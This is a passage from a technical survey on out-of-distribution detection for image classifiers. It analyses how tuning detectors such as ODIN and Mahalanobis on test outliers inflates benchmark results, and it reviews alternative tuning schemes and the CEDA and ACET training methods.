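Tajwar and colleagues searched 44 settings of ODIN on the same outliers they used for scoring. If all 44 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be too high by about 2.2 standard errors on average, or 0.006. The actual bias must be smaller, because every setting is tested on the same images and the errors mostly rise and fall together. The two original papers avoid this bias because they excluded the tuning images from the score. Gains of 0.05 or 0.15 must therefore come almost entirely from knowing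 which outlier dataset will be used in the test.

The best values of $\varepsilon$ that Liang and colleagues selected for two kinds of network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, show what that knowledge consists of.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, crops | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |
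| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, crops | 0 | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 |

The best pixel step for crops from LSUN photographs was zero with a CIFAR-10 classifier but the largest in the table with a CIFAR-100 classifier. Nobody could have predicted this from the in-distribution images. The best temperature, by contrast, was 1000 for every photographic dataset here.

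Liang and colleagues also tried each setting on the other datasets, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". This is nearly true for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where six of the seven tuning datasets led to the same results. The choice mattered more for the Wide ResNet. When tuned on LSUN crops, the detector accepted 21.8% of the LSUN crops and 32.9% of the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images (FPR95). When tuned on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, it accepted 31.3% of the LSUN crops and 25.5% of the Tiny ImageNet images.

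The average over the five photographic datasets is a fairer measure of how much separate tuning helps. MSP accepted 39.0% of the outliers, and ODIN accepted 21.9% when tuned separately for each dataset. With a single setting for all datasets, ODIN accepted 25.2% when the setting was chosen on Gaussian noise and 27.3% when it was chosen on LSUN crops, the worst choice. ODIN's advantage over MSP in this experiment therefore doesn't depend on separate tuning, but its ranking against a detector that accepts 24% would.

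The Mahalanobis detector has more to tune and depends more on the tuning dataset. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) tuned it on one dataset at a time and tested it on others, using a CIFAR-100 classifier, in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. Other shrunken photographs or Gaussian noise worked best for tuning it to detect shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, while MNIST digits or notMNIST letters worked best for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. An experimenter who tunes on the test dataset gets the right choice in both cases, even without knowing why it is right.

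Some of that knowledge is about how the image files were prepared more than what they show. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images released with ODIN have a black frame two pixels wide. They removed it and repeated the test with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. On the cropped LSUN images, MSP's score fell from 0.829 to 0.785 and ODIN's from 0.947 to 0.879, so about a fifth of ODIN's lead over MSP had depended on the frame.

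### Sixteen pairs with and without tuning

Tajwar and colleagues ran the most direct test of how separate tuning affects a ranking. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and matched these datasets with seven outlier datasets to form 16 pairs. They repeated everything with 10% of the training images and averaged each result over three runs. In the untuned version, ODIN used $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$ on every pair, and the Mahalanobis detector used one layer and no pixel step. In the tuned version, they tried every setting on each pair and kept the one with the highest AUROC. They left out the Mahalanobis layer weights in both versions.

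Their own method, POD, compares an image with 20 training images from each class. It averages the squared distances within each class, and the lowest average determines the score. POD has nothing to tune for each pair, but the test outliers still influenced its design, because the researchers preferred this way of averaging partly for its consistent performance across their test pairs.

The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the first method had the higher AUROC. Ties went to the method with the lower FPR95, computed with outliers as the positives.

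| Comparison | All training data, untuned | All training data, tuned | 10% of the data, untuned | 10% of the data, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| POD beats MSP | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| POD beats ODIN | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

With all the training data, all three methods beat MSP on at least 13 pairs, and the Mahalanobis detector beats the other two on most pairs, with or without separate tuning for each test dataset. Tuning changes only the comparison of POD with ODIN, from a clear win for POD to a draw. Three of the four pairs that switched have CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, with SVHN, Tiny ImageNet or LSUN as the outliers. With SVHN as the outliers, tuning raised ODIN from 0.812 to 0.962, while POD stayed at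 0.837.

Tuning raised the AUROC by 0.022 on average for both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, but the gains were uneven. Nearly all of ODIN's gain came from four pairs, and on the other twelve it gained 0.005 or less. Neither detector gained anything on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 or STL-10, because the best pixel step was zero. On a benchmark made up of such near pairs, tuning on the test outliers would barely change the scores.

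The win counts also hide changes on individual pairs. With all the data, the published totals for the Mahalanobis detector against ODIN are 12 wins untuned and 11 tuned, although the detailed results give 12 both times. The winner changed on four pairs, two in each direction. With 10% of the data, the Mahalanobis detector's total rose only from 3 to 6, but nine of the 16 results reversed because it lost all three of the pairs it had been winning and won six new ones. Most of the new margins are tiny, but the changes behind them include a large one for ODIN on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.555, which is worse than MSP, to 0.935.

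Tuning increased the Mahalanobis detector's wins over MSP from 7 to 10, and all three new wins came from the SVHN classifier. Before tuning, the two methods were within 0.002 of each other on all six of that classifier's pairs, including three ties decided by the second metric. Tuning raised the Mahalanobis detector's result by about 0.03 on each pair, enough to win all six. The winner stayed the same on all ten CIFAR pairs.

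The list of ODIN settings includes $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which is MSP, so a search for the highest AUROC should at least match MSP on the same network for all 16 pairs. But with all the data, the table gives tuned ODIN a lower AUROC than MSP on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (0.858 to 0.867) and against CelebA (0.725 to 0.743). That can't be quite right, and the search probably skipped the MSP setting.

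Tajwar and colleagues consider the tuned results more consistent and suggest that researchers study narrower problems such as this one. Some of the added consistency is automatic, because a detector that includes MSP as a special case and is tuned using the correct answers should never lose to MSP. The amount of training data also changed the ranking more than tuning did. Tuning changed no entry by more than 4, while cutting the data to 10% without any tuning reduced the Mahalanobis detector's wins over ODIN from 12 to 3. The researchers attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few images.

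### What separate tuning is good for

One defence of this practice is that it shows the best a method can do, so a poor result can't be blamed on badly chosen settings. This argument works well for negative results. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Tajwar and colleagues chose the pixel step that worked best for the Mahalanobis detector on the same images they scored, and it still reached only 0.753, against 0.781 for MSP. Techapanurak and colleagues tuned the full version, including its layer weights, on part of Food-101, a set of food photographs, and tested it on Food-101. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet it reached 0.671, against 0.844 for MSP. A detector that does poorly even with this tuning is unlikely to do better with values chosen on another dataset.

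Positive results are harder to interpret, because the best a method can reach depends on how much there is to adjust. MSP has one result for each pair, while ODIN has the best of 44 or 210. A sufficiently flexible rule can separate almost any test dataset it is fitted on and still do much worse on others, as Lee and Kang's linear rule did. A single detector may also be unable to match the best results on every dataset. With the best setting for each dataset, the Wide ResNet above wrongly accepted 21.8% of the LSUN crops and 25.5% of the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, but no setting that Liang and colleagues chose achieved both. A deployed system that receives both kinds of image has to use one setting, unless it can already tell them apart.

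The other defence is that some users know what their outliers will be. A factory camera may record the same few foreign objects every week, and its owner can photograph a thousand of them. Mondal and colleagues think such cases are rare, since realistic outliers can be expensive or sensitive to collect and the available ones may not cover what turns up later. Even in these cases, a user with examples of the outliers can train on them, so the tuned detectors should be compared with a classifier trained to reject those objects. With SVHN as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on SVHN images reached an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.967 for ODIN and 0.991 for the Mahalanobis detector after tuning on SVHN. That classifier used a different network and was trained on far more than a thousand SVHN images, so the gap might be smaller for the factory owner.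 But a user who can train on the outliers has little reason to care which detector does best after tuning two or three values.

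## Tuning the detector without the test outliers

Most users can't collect their outliers in advance, so they have to tune a detector on other images. Researchers have tried a second outlier dataset, one tuning set shared by all tests, noise or altered images, and the in-distribution dataset alone. All of these can keep the test outliers out of the tuning, but they lead to different settings. In one comparison of five detectors on CIFAR-100, changing the tuning images moved one detector from last place to second.

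### Tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure with three datasets, which they call OD-test:

1. Split the in-distribution dataset into training, validation and test images, and train the classifier on the training images.
2. Pick one outlier dataset for tuning. Find the detector settings, including the threshold, that best separate the validation images from these outliers.
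3. Keep those settings and measure accuracy on the in-distribution test images against each of the other outlier datasets in turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other outlier dataset as the tuning set, and average the results.

Accuracy is the share of images that the detector correctly accepts or rejects. Both groups have equal weight, so guessing gives 50%.

The datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, plus two kinds of noise. SVHN is not included, so the published results don't cover CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Six of the datasets serve as in-distribution data, each with eight possible outlier sets, for a total of 48 pairs. Shafaei and colleagues used 46, presumably leaving out CIFAR-10 with STL-10 in both directions because the two share nine classes. Without those two pairs, four in-distribution datasets have 8 × 7 = 56 combinations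 of tuning and test outliers each, and the other two have 7 × 6 = 42 each. The total is 308, which matches the number of triplets they report.

The same count implies that they sometimes tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, for instance when MNIST was the in-distribution dataset. So the third dataset is not always very different from the second, even though they recommend datasets with no shared labels.

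One method was an ordinary binary classifier trained to tell the in-distribution images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was only 68%. If it still accepted nearly every in-distribution image, it must have rejected only about 36% of the new outliers. The methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN was the best method on the larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%.

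These accuracies also depend on whether the threshold works for the new outliers, so they are not comparable with AUROC. Suppose the in-distribution images have confidences above 0.8 and the tuning outliers have confidences below 0.3. A threshold of 0.55 separates them. If the test outliers have confidences between 0.6 and 0.7, the detector accepts them all and its accuracy is 50%, yet the AUROC is 1.0. A user could avoid this failure by setting the threshold on in-distribution images alone, as in FPR95.

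The procedure requires 308 evaluations per method instead of 46, but most of them take little compute. MSP and ODIN use the same trained classifier throughout, so only the search for settings is repeated. The binary classifier takes the most compute because it needs a new network for each of the 46 pairs. A large gap between a detector's results on new images from the tuning dataset and its results on a third dataset is the clearest sign of a problem.

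### How much the tuning dataset matters

Techapanurak and colleagues ran a version of OD-test that measures AUROC and includes SVHN. They also tuned the same detectors the older way, on the test dataset, so the two procedures can be compared on the same kinds of network. The table shows AUROC with SVHN as the test outliers. "Other" is the average over tuning datasets other than SVHN.

| Classifier | MSP | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | ODIN, other | Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | Mahalanobis, other |
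|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.898 | 0.989 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.774 | 0.916 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.935 | 0.831 | 0.980 | 0.867 |

(The paper's description of its detailed results says that each row names the tuning dataset. The MSP values show that the rows must be test datasets, because they match the values given for those test datasets elsewhere in the paper.)

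Changing the tuning dataset takes the Mahalanobis detector from far better than MSP to clearly worse on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but hardly matters on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet. A researcher who tested only the Wide ResNet would conclude that the detector's settings carry over well.

The average AUROC is 0.829, but at least one result must be below 0.4. The results have a standard deviation of 0.279, so their variance is about 0.078. AUROC can't exceed 1, and values between $a$ and 1 with mean $\mu$ have a variance of at most $(1-\mu)(\mu-a)$, so $a$ must be below 0.4. In at least one case, the tuned detector must have usually rated SVHN images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. An average over tuning datasets should always be reported with the worst result, since a user gets only one of these outcomes.

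### One tuning set for every test dataset

Tuning takes less computation when every test uses the same tuning outliers, because each classifier needs only one search. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues tune on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out categories and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They try each setting on a detector's list, keep the one that best separates the two groups by AUROC, and use it on all six test datasets. They reserve the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the final score. Anyone can repeat the search with the same images.

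The table gives average AUROC over three training runs. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses the same tuning outliers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.463 | 0.660 |

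On CIFAR-10, MSP beats both detectors that were meant to replace it. But in the original Mahalanobis experiments, both detectors were tuned on SVHN images and clearly beat MSP at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

Losing access to the test outliers can't fully explain these results, because the networks and the test datasets changed too. Zhang and colleagues added near datasets and excluded the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images with resizing noise, on which the Mahalanobis detector had done especially well. In the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, tuning on the test outliers raised ODIN's AUROC by only 0.022 on average. A gain of that size would close most of ODIN's gap to MSP on the far datasets (0.028) but less than half of its gap on the near ones (0.052).

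The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector does worst, although adding layers helped greatly in the original experiments, where the layer weights were tuned on SVHN images. Extra layers aren't harmful in themselves. Hsu and colleagues weighted every layer equally, used no outliers for tuning, and reached 0.980 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a DenseNet. With a ResNet-34, their version reached only 0.878, about the same as MSP.

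Large differences between training runs are another warning sign. On the near datasets, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.019 for ODIN and 0.024 for the last-layer Mahalanobis detector, but 0.003 for MSP. In a single run, ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector could easily have scored a few points higher or lower.

A shared tuning set also has to be kept out of the test. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST classifier with generated outliers as an extra class and chose its settings partly by the AUROC on notMNIST. The classifier's perfect AUROC on notMNIST is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar images. Its AUROC of 0.996 on handwritten letters is better evidence, especially since ODIN reached only 0.944 there despite being tuned separately for each test dataset.

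### Noise and altered images

An experimenter with no outlier dataset at all can make tuning outliers. Mondal and colleagues test two ways of doing this. For Gaussian noise, they draw every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then clip it to the range from 0 to 255. For adversarial images, they change each in-distribution image $x$ with label $y$ slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss $L$:

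$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y)\bigr).$$

Both methods take little compute. Noise requires no network, and an adversarial image takes one forward and one backward pass. But the experimenter has to choose the strength of the noise or of the adversarial change. Techapanurak and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis paper proposed tuning on adversarial images to avoid using outliers, but didn't explain how to choose the strength of the change.

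Mondal and colleagues try three strengths of each kind of noise. They tune the detector at each strength, test it on newly generated images, and keep the strength with the best score. This rule is automatic, but it compares scores on tasks of different difficulty. It will tend to pick the noise that is easiest to detect, which may not be the noise that best prepares a detector for house numbers or textures.

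Noise can also be too easy to detect to help choose a setting. If thirty settings all separate it perfectly from CIFAR-10, the search cannot rank them, although they may perform very differently on photographs. An experimenter can check for this by counting how many settings tie for the best score.

Adversarial images have a different weakness, which is that they still show familiar classes such as frogs and ships. A detector tuned on them may therefore respond to the alteration instead of to unfamiliar content. That may be why ODIN, when tuned on adversarial images, performed worse than MSP in the original Mahalanobis experiments with SVHN as the test outliers.

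### Choosing the pixel step from in-distribution scores

ODIN's difficult setting is $\varepsilon$, the size of the small change it makes to each pixel before scoring an image. In Generalized ODIN, Hsu and colleagues choose it with in-distribution validation images alone. Writing $\tilde x_\varepsilon$ for the altered image, $S$ for the score and $V$ for the validation images, they pick

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in V}S(\tilde x_\varepsilon).$$

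The search covers six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, each twice the one before. If a value overshoots, the suggested fix is to halve it. The search needs no class labels and takes only a few passes over the validation images.

The formula measures how much the pixel step raises the scores of in-distribution images, but not how much it raises the scores of outliers. The reasoning is that the step usually raises in-distribution scores more, so a large increase in those scores should be enough to separate the two groups. But suppose a small step raises in-distribution scores by 0.10 and outlier scores by 0.02, while a larger step raises them by 0.12 and 0.11. The rule selects the larger step, even though the difference between the two increases shrinks from 0.08 to 0.01.

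When Hsu and colleagues applied this rule to ordinary ODIN, with the temperature fixed at 1000, the result depended heavily on the classifier. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, ODIN beat MSP on all eight outlier datasets. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, it beat MSP on the two kinds of noise but lost on all six image datasets, scoring 0.639 on SVHN against 0.877 for MSP. The fixed temperature may have contributed to these losses.

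A user with no outliers cannot directly notice such a failure. Testing on a few held-out classes or comparing the detector with MSP on any easily obtained outlier dataset might reveal it.

### Scores with nothing left to tune

The other half of Generalized ODIN is a change to the classifier itself. Hsu and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary classifier's probabilities assume the image is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

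$$p(\text{class}\mid\text{in},x)=\frac{p(\text{class},\text{in}\mid x)}{p(\text{in}\mid x)} .$$

An outlier might have only a 0.10 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being an in-distribution dog. The classifier is still confident that it is a dog, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9. The detector therefore computes each logit as a quotient, $f_k(x)=h_k(x)/g(x)$, and uses the largest $h_k$ as the detection score. Training on only in-distribution images doesn't force $h_k$ and $g$ to behave like the two probabilities, but the quotient structure allows them to.

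Techapanurak and colleagues arrived at nearly the same classifier from a different direction. They replace the usual logit with a cosine, which measures the angle between the image's features $h(x)$ and a learned weight vector $w_k$ for each class:

$$\cos\theta_k=\frac{w_k^{\top}h(x)}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert},\qquad p_k(x)=\frac{e^{s(x)\cos\theta_k}}{\sum_l e^{s(x)\cos\theta_l}} .$$

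The network learns the scale $s(x)$ along with its other weights, and the largest cosine is the detection score. In the version of Generalized ODIN that its paper reports as most robust, $h_k$ is also a cosine, and $1/g$ plays the role of $s$.

A cosine depends on the direction of the features, not their size. With features (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), the ordinary logit is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. If the features grow to (30, 40), the logit rises to 30 but the cosine stays at 0.6. An outlier therefore can't get a high score just by having large features, as it can with ordinary logits.

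With a DenseNet, CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers, the cosine score reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.989 for a Mahalanobis detector tuned on SVHN images. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the cosine score reached 0.969 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.965. The cosine score was also the fastest of the three methods timed, taking 0.08 seconds for 128 images, compared with 0.19 for ODIN and 0.67 for the Mahalanobis detector.

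The method requires a new classifier, which is often less accurate. The test accuracy of the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, for example, fell from 81.0% to 78.5%. If this loss matters, Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping an ordinary network for the labels and using the new one only for detection, which means running both.

Generalized ODIN still has the pixel step, but the step often makes little difference. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the cosine version's AUROC from 0.918 to 0.959 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, which contain resizing noise, but lowered it slightly on SVHN, from 0.936 to 0.932.

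Results on outliers can still shape the design of a method that has no settings to tune. Techapanurak and colleagues tested fixed values of the scale $s$ with shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. On CIFAR-10, a scale of 32 was best, with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.871 at a scale of 64. On CIFAR-100, 64 was best, with an AUROC of 0.957. Letting the network learn the scale removes the need to choose one. But they also exempted the last layer from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because this worked better. In the same test, the exemption raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.952 to 0.977. Other researchers can reuse the design without any outliers, but its success on photographs similar to those in Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence than its success on SVHN.

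Testing on larger images is a good check on such designs. In Zhang and colleagues' suite, Generalized ODIN is slightly better than MSP on near outliers for CIFAR-10 (0.891 against 0.880) but worse for the thousand-class ImageNet (0.708 against 0.760).

### Hiding some of the classifier's own classes

Mondal and colleagues tune a detector on classes that a network has never seen, all taken from the in-distribution dataset. On CIFAR-10, with two hidden classes, the procedure works like this:

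1. Draw two classes at random, say cats and trucks.
2. Train a ResNet-18 on the 40,000 training images of the other eight classes. The 10,000 images of cats and trucks are outliers for this network.
3. Repeat with new random draws until there are ten networks.
4. For each network, sample several tuning sets with equal numbers of familiar and hidden-class images.
5. Search for the detector values $\phi$ with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
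6. Do the same with one, three, four and five hidden classes. Draw new tuning sets, measure each winner again, and keep the values with the highest AUROC.
7. Apply those values to the original ten-class network, and only then test on real outliers.

With $N$ networks and $S$ tuning sets for each, the search in step 5 maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}\bigl(\phi;\,f_i,\,A_{ij},\,B_{ij}\bigr),$$

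where $f_i$ is a network and $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are its familiar and hidden-class images. Averaging over many draws matters because the classes differ so much. Hidden cats are hard to detect when the network knows dogs, while hidden trucks may be easier if the network knows mostly animals.

CIFAR-10 needs 50 networks because there are five possible numbers of hidden classes and ten draws for each. CIFAR-100 needs 80. Mondal and colleagues report about half an hour per experiment on a workstation. If an experiment means one network, CIFAR-10 takes roughly 25 hours. Adding detectors to the comparison doesn't add much time, since they all use the same networks.

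Two details are worth changing in a new experiment. As written, the algorithm draws the familiar tuning images from the network's training images. A network is usually more confident about those than about new images of the same classes, so held-back images would give a more realistic test. Also, with one hidden class there are only ten possible choices, and ten independent random draws would cover between six and seven of them on average, so it is better to hide each class once.

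### What changes with the tuning images

Mondal and colleagues compare five detectors that work on the network's internal features. KNN measures the distance to the $K$-th nearest training image. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes all but the largest. VRA treats low, middle and high feature values differently, and PLF reshapes them with a more flexible curve made of line segments.

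They also tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that the choice of dataset can change the rankings. The effect is clear when the tuning images are synthetic. The table averages their published AUROCs over the six test datasets for each CIFAR classifier.

| Detector | Values to tune | CIFAR-10: noise | Adversarial | Hidden classes | CIFAR-100: noise | Adversarial | Hidden classes |
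|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.745 | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.808 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-100, PLF ranks last after tuning on noise and second after tuning on hidden classes. Tuning on noise hurts the two detectors with the most values to tune more than the others, probably because they have the most ways to fit the noise. With MNIST as the test outliers for CIFAR-100, PLF scores 0.518 after tuning on noise, barely above chance, and 0.787 after tuning on hidden classes. On the same pair, ASH scores higher after tuning on noise (0.787) than after tuning on hidden classes (0.738).

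Most of the benefit comes from not tuning on noise. Tuning on adversarial images brings PLF on CIFAR-100 to 0.801. The hidden classes add only 0.008 and require training 80 more networks. The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger, at 0.018.

The nearest-neighbour (KNN) results barely change in this table, but they can change more on other datasets. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 and iNaturalist's plants as outliers, KNN scored 0.638 after tuning on noise and 0.860 after tuning on hidden classes. The search could choose any $K$ up to 500, so even a detector with a single setting can be tuned badly.

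Tuning on the shared Tiny ImageNet set sometimes gives better results than tuning on the hidden classes. On CIFAR-10, MSP has an AUROC of 0.880 on near outliers and 0.907 on far ones.

| Detector | Near, Tiny ImageNet | Near, hidden classes | Far, Tiny ImageNet | Far, hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.807 |
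| VRA | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| PLF | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.906 |

On near outliers, VRA and PLF do better than MSP when tuned on Tiny ImageNet and worse when tuned on hidden classes. Tiny ImageNet is also one of the two near test datasets, so tuning on it may give them an unfair advantage on near outliers. But PLF also does better on the far datasets when tuned on Tiny ImageNet than when tuned on hidden classes, and none of those datasets comes from Tiny ImageNet, so the overlap can't fully explain the difference.

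Ten classes may offer too little variety for setting seven values. PLF's results on CIFAR-100 support this, since the two tuning methods differ by less than 0.003 on both near and far outliers when there are a hundred classes.

Hidden classes also resemble the classes that remain, so tuning on them may favour settings that detect near outliers better but far outliers worse. On ImageNet, tuning PLF on hidden classes instead of photographs from OpenImage-O raised its near AUROC from 0.768 to 0.781 but lowered its far AUROC from 0.953 to 0.919. OpenImage-O is also one of the far test datasets, so part of the difference in far AUROC may arise because those tuning photographs share a source with some of the test photographs.

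Choosing the number of hidden classes has the same weakness as choosing the strength of noise, because hiding ten classes and hiding forty create tasks of different difficulty. Mondal and colleagues report results for each number on a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For ASH, KNN and PLF, their rule selected ten hidden classes. Of the four numbers they tried, ten gave the lowest average AUROC on the real test outliers, or tied for the lowest. The best number would have raised each detector's average AUROC by about 0.009, which is small but as large as some of the differences between detectors in the tables above.

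## A complete run on the four datasets with no access to test outliers

The 2019 protocol of Hein and colleagues bars tuning for each test dataset, which Liang and colleagues did with ODIN, and training on a test dataset, which Lee and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Hein and colleagues trained on synthetic noise instead of real outliers and used plain confidence as the score, so there was no detector to tune. Later papers repeated much of this run with other networks, and in one of them the method's largest gain on CIFAR-10 became a loss.

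### Why confidence can grow without limit

The same paper's proof that ReLU networks become almost certain far from their training data starts from the finitely many regions into which such a network divides the input space. These regions are convex, and in each one the logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ per class. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line away from the origin, and the proof follows this line:

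1. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line can't leave a region and return to it later. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)^\top x+a_k-a_l$.
3. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so

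$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\left[\alpha (v_k-v_l)^\top x+a_k-a_l\right]}}\;\longrightarrow\;1 .$$

Suppose three classes have $v_k^\top x$ equal to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with constants $a_k$ of 0, 1 and 0. At $\alpha=1$ the network predicts the second class with a confidence of 0.57. At $\alpha=10$ it predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.72, and at $\alpha=50$ that confidence exceeds 0.999.

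The theorem requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, because two such classes could stay tied however large $\alpha$ gets. It also excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger. Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to change. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training images. Far from all the bumps, every logit is close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability.

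### What changes when pixels have limits

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no test image can be arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains inside this range. They multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident, then moved the result back into the valid range. "Plain" means ordinary training, and ACET is the stronger of their two training methods.

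| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed, plain | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor needed, ACET | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Still above 95% confidence in the valid range, plain | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Still above 95% confidence in the valid range, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The two CIFAR-100 networks need the same factor, but inside the valid range one is overconfident on almost every image and the other on none. The theorem applies to both networks, so it can't predict which will do better on a benchmark.

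The table also shows a weakness of ACET within the valid range. At a factor of 49.8, about 98% of the values in a uniform noise image are at the maximum, which makes the image nearly white. The SVHN network still assigns more than 95% confidence to half of these images.

### CEDA and ACET

The simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a penalty for confidence on noise images $Z$ to the usual training loss:

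$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Bigl[\max_k\log p_k(Z)\Bigr].$$

The penalty is the logarithm of the confidence. With ten classes, it is −0.11 at a confidence of 0.9 and −2.30 at the minimum confidence of 0.1. It works much like the confidence loss of Lee and colleagues, with noise as the training outliers. All the experiments use $\lambda=1$, so half of every batch is noise.

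Low confidence on a noise image doesn't guarantee low confidence on slightly different ones. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore penalises the highest confidence that a search can find near each noise image:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\log p_k(u)\Bigr],\qquad \epsilon=0.3 .$$

The search may change each pixel value by up to 0.3, or about 77 of 255 grey levels. During training it takes 40 steps of 0.0075 in the direction that raises the confidence, just enough to reach that limit. Each training batch therefore needs about 40 extra forward and backward passes for its noise half, which makes ACET much slower to train than CEDA. At test time the search takes 200 steps of the same size, enough to cross the permitted range more than twice.

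The noise recipe uses no images from outside the in-distribution dataset:

1. Make half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half by drawing every pixel value uniformly at random.
2. Blur each image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation lies between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels.
3. Stretch the values so that they again span the full range from 0 to 1.

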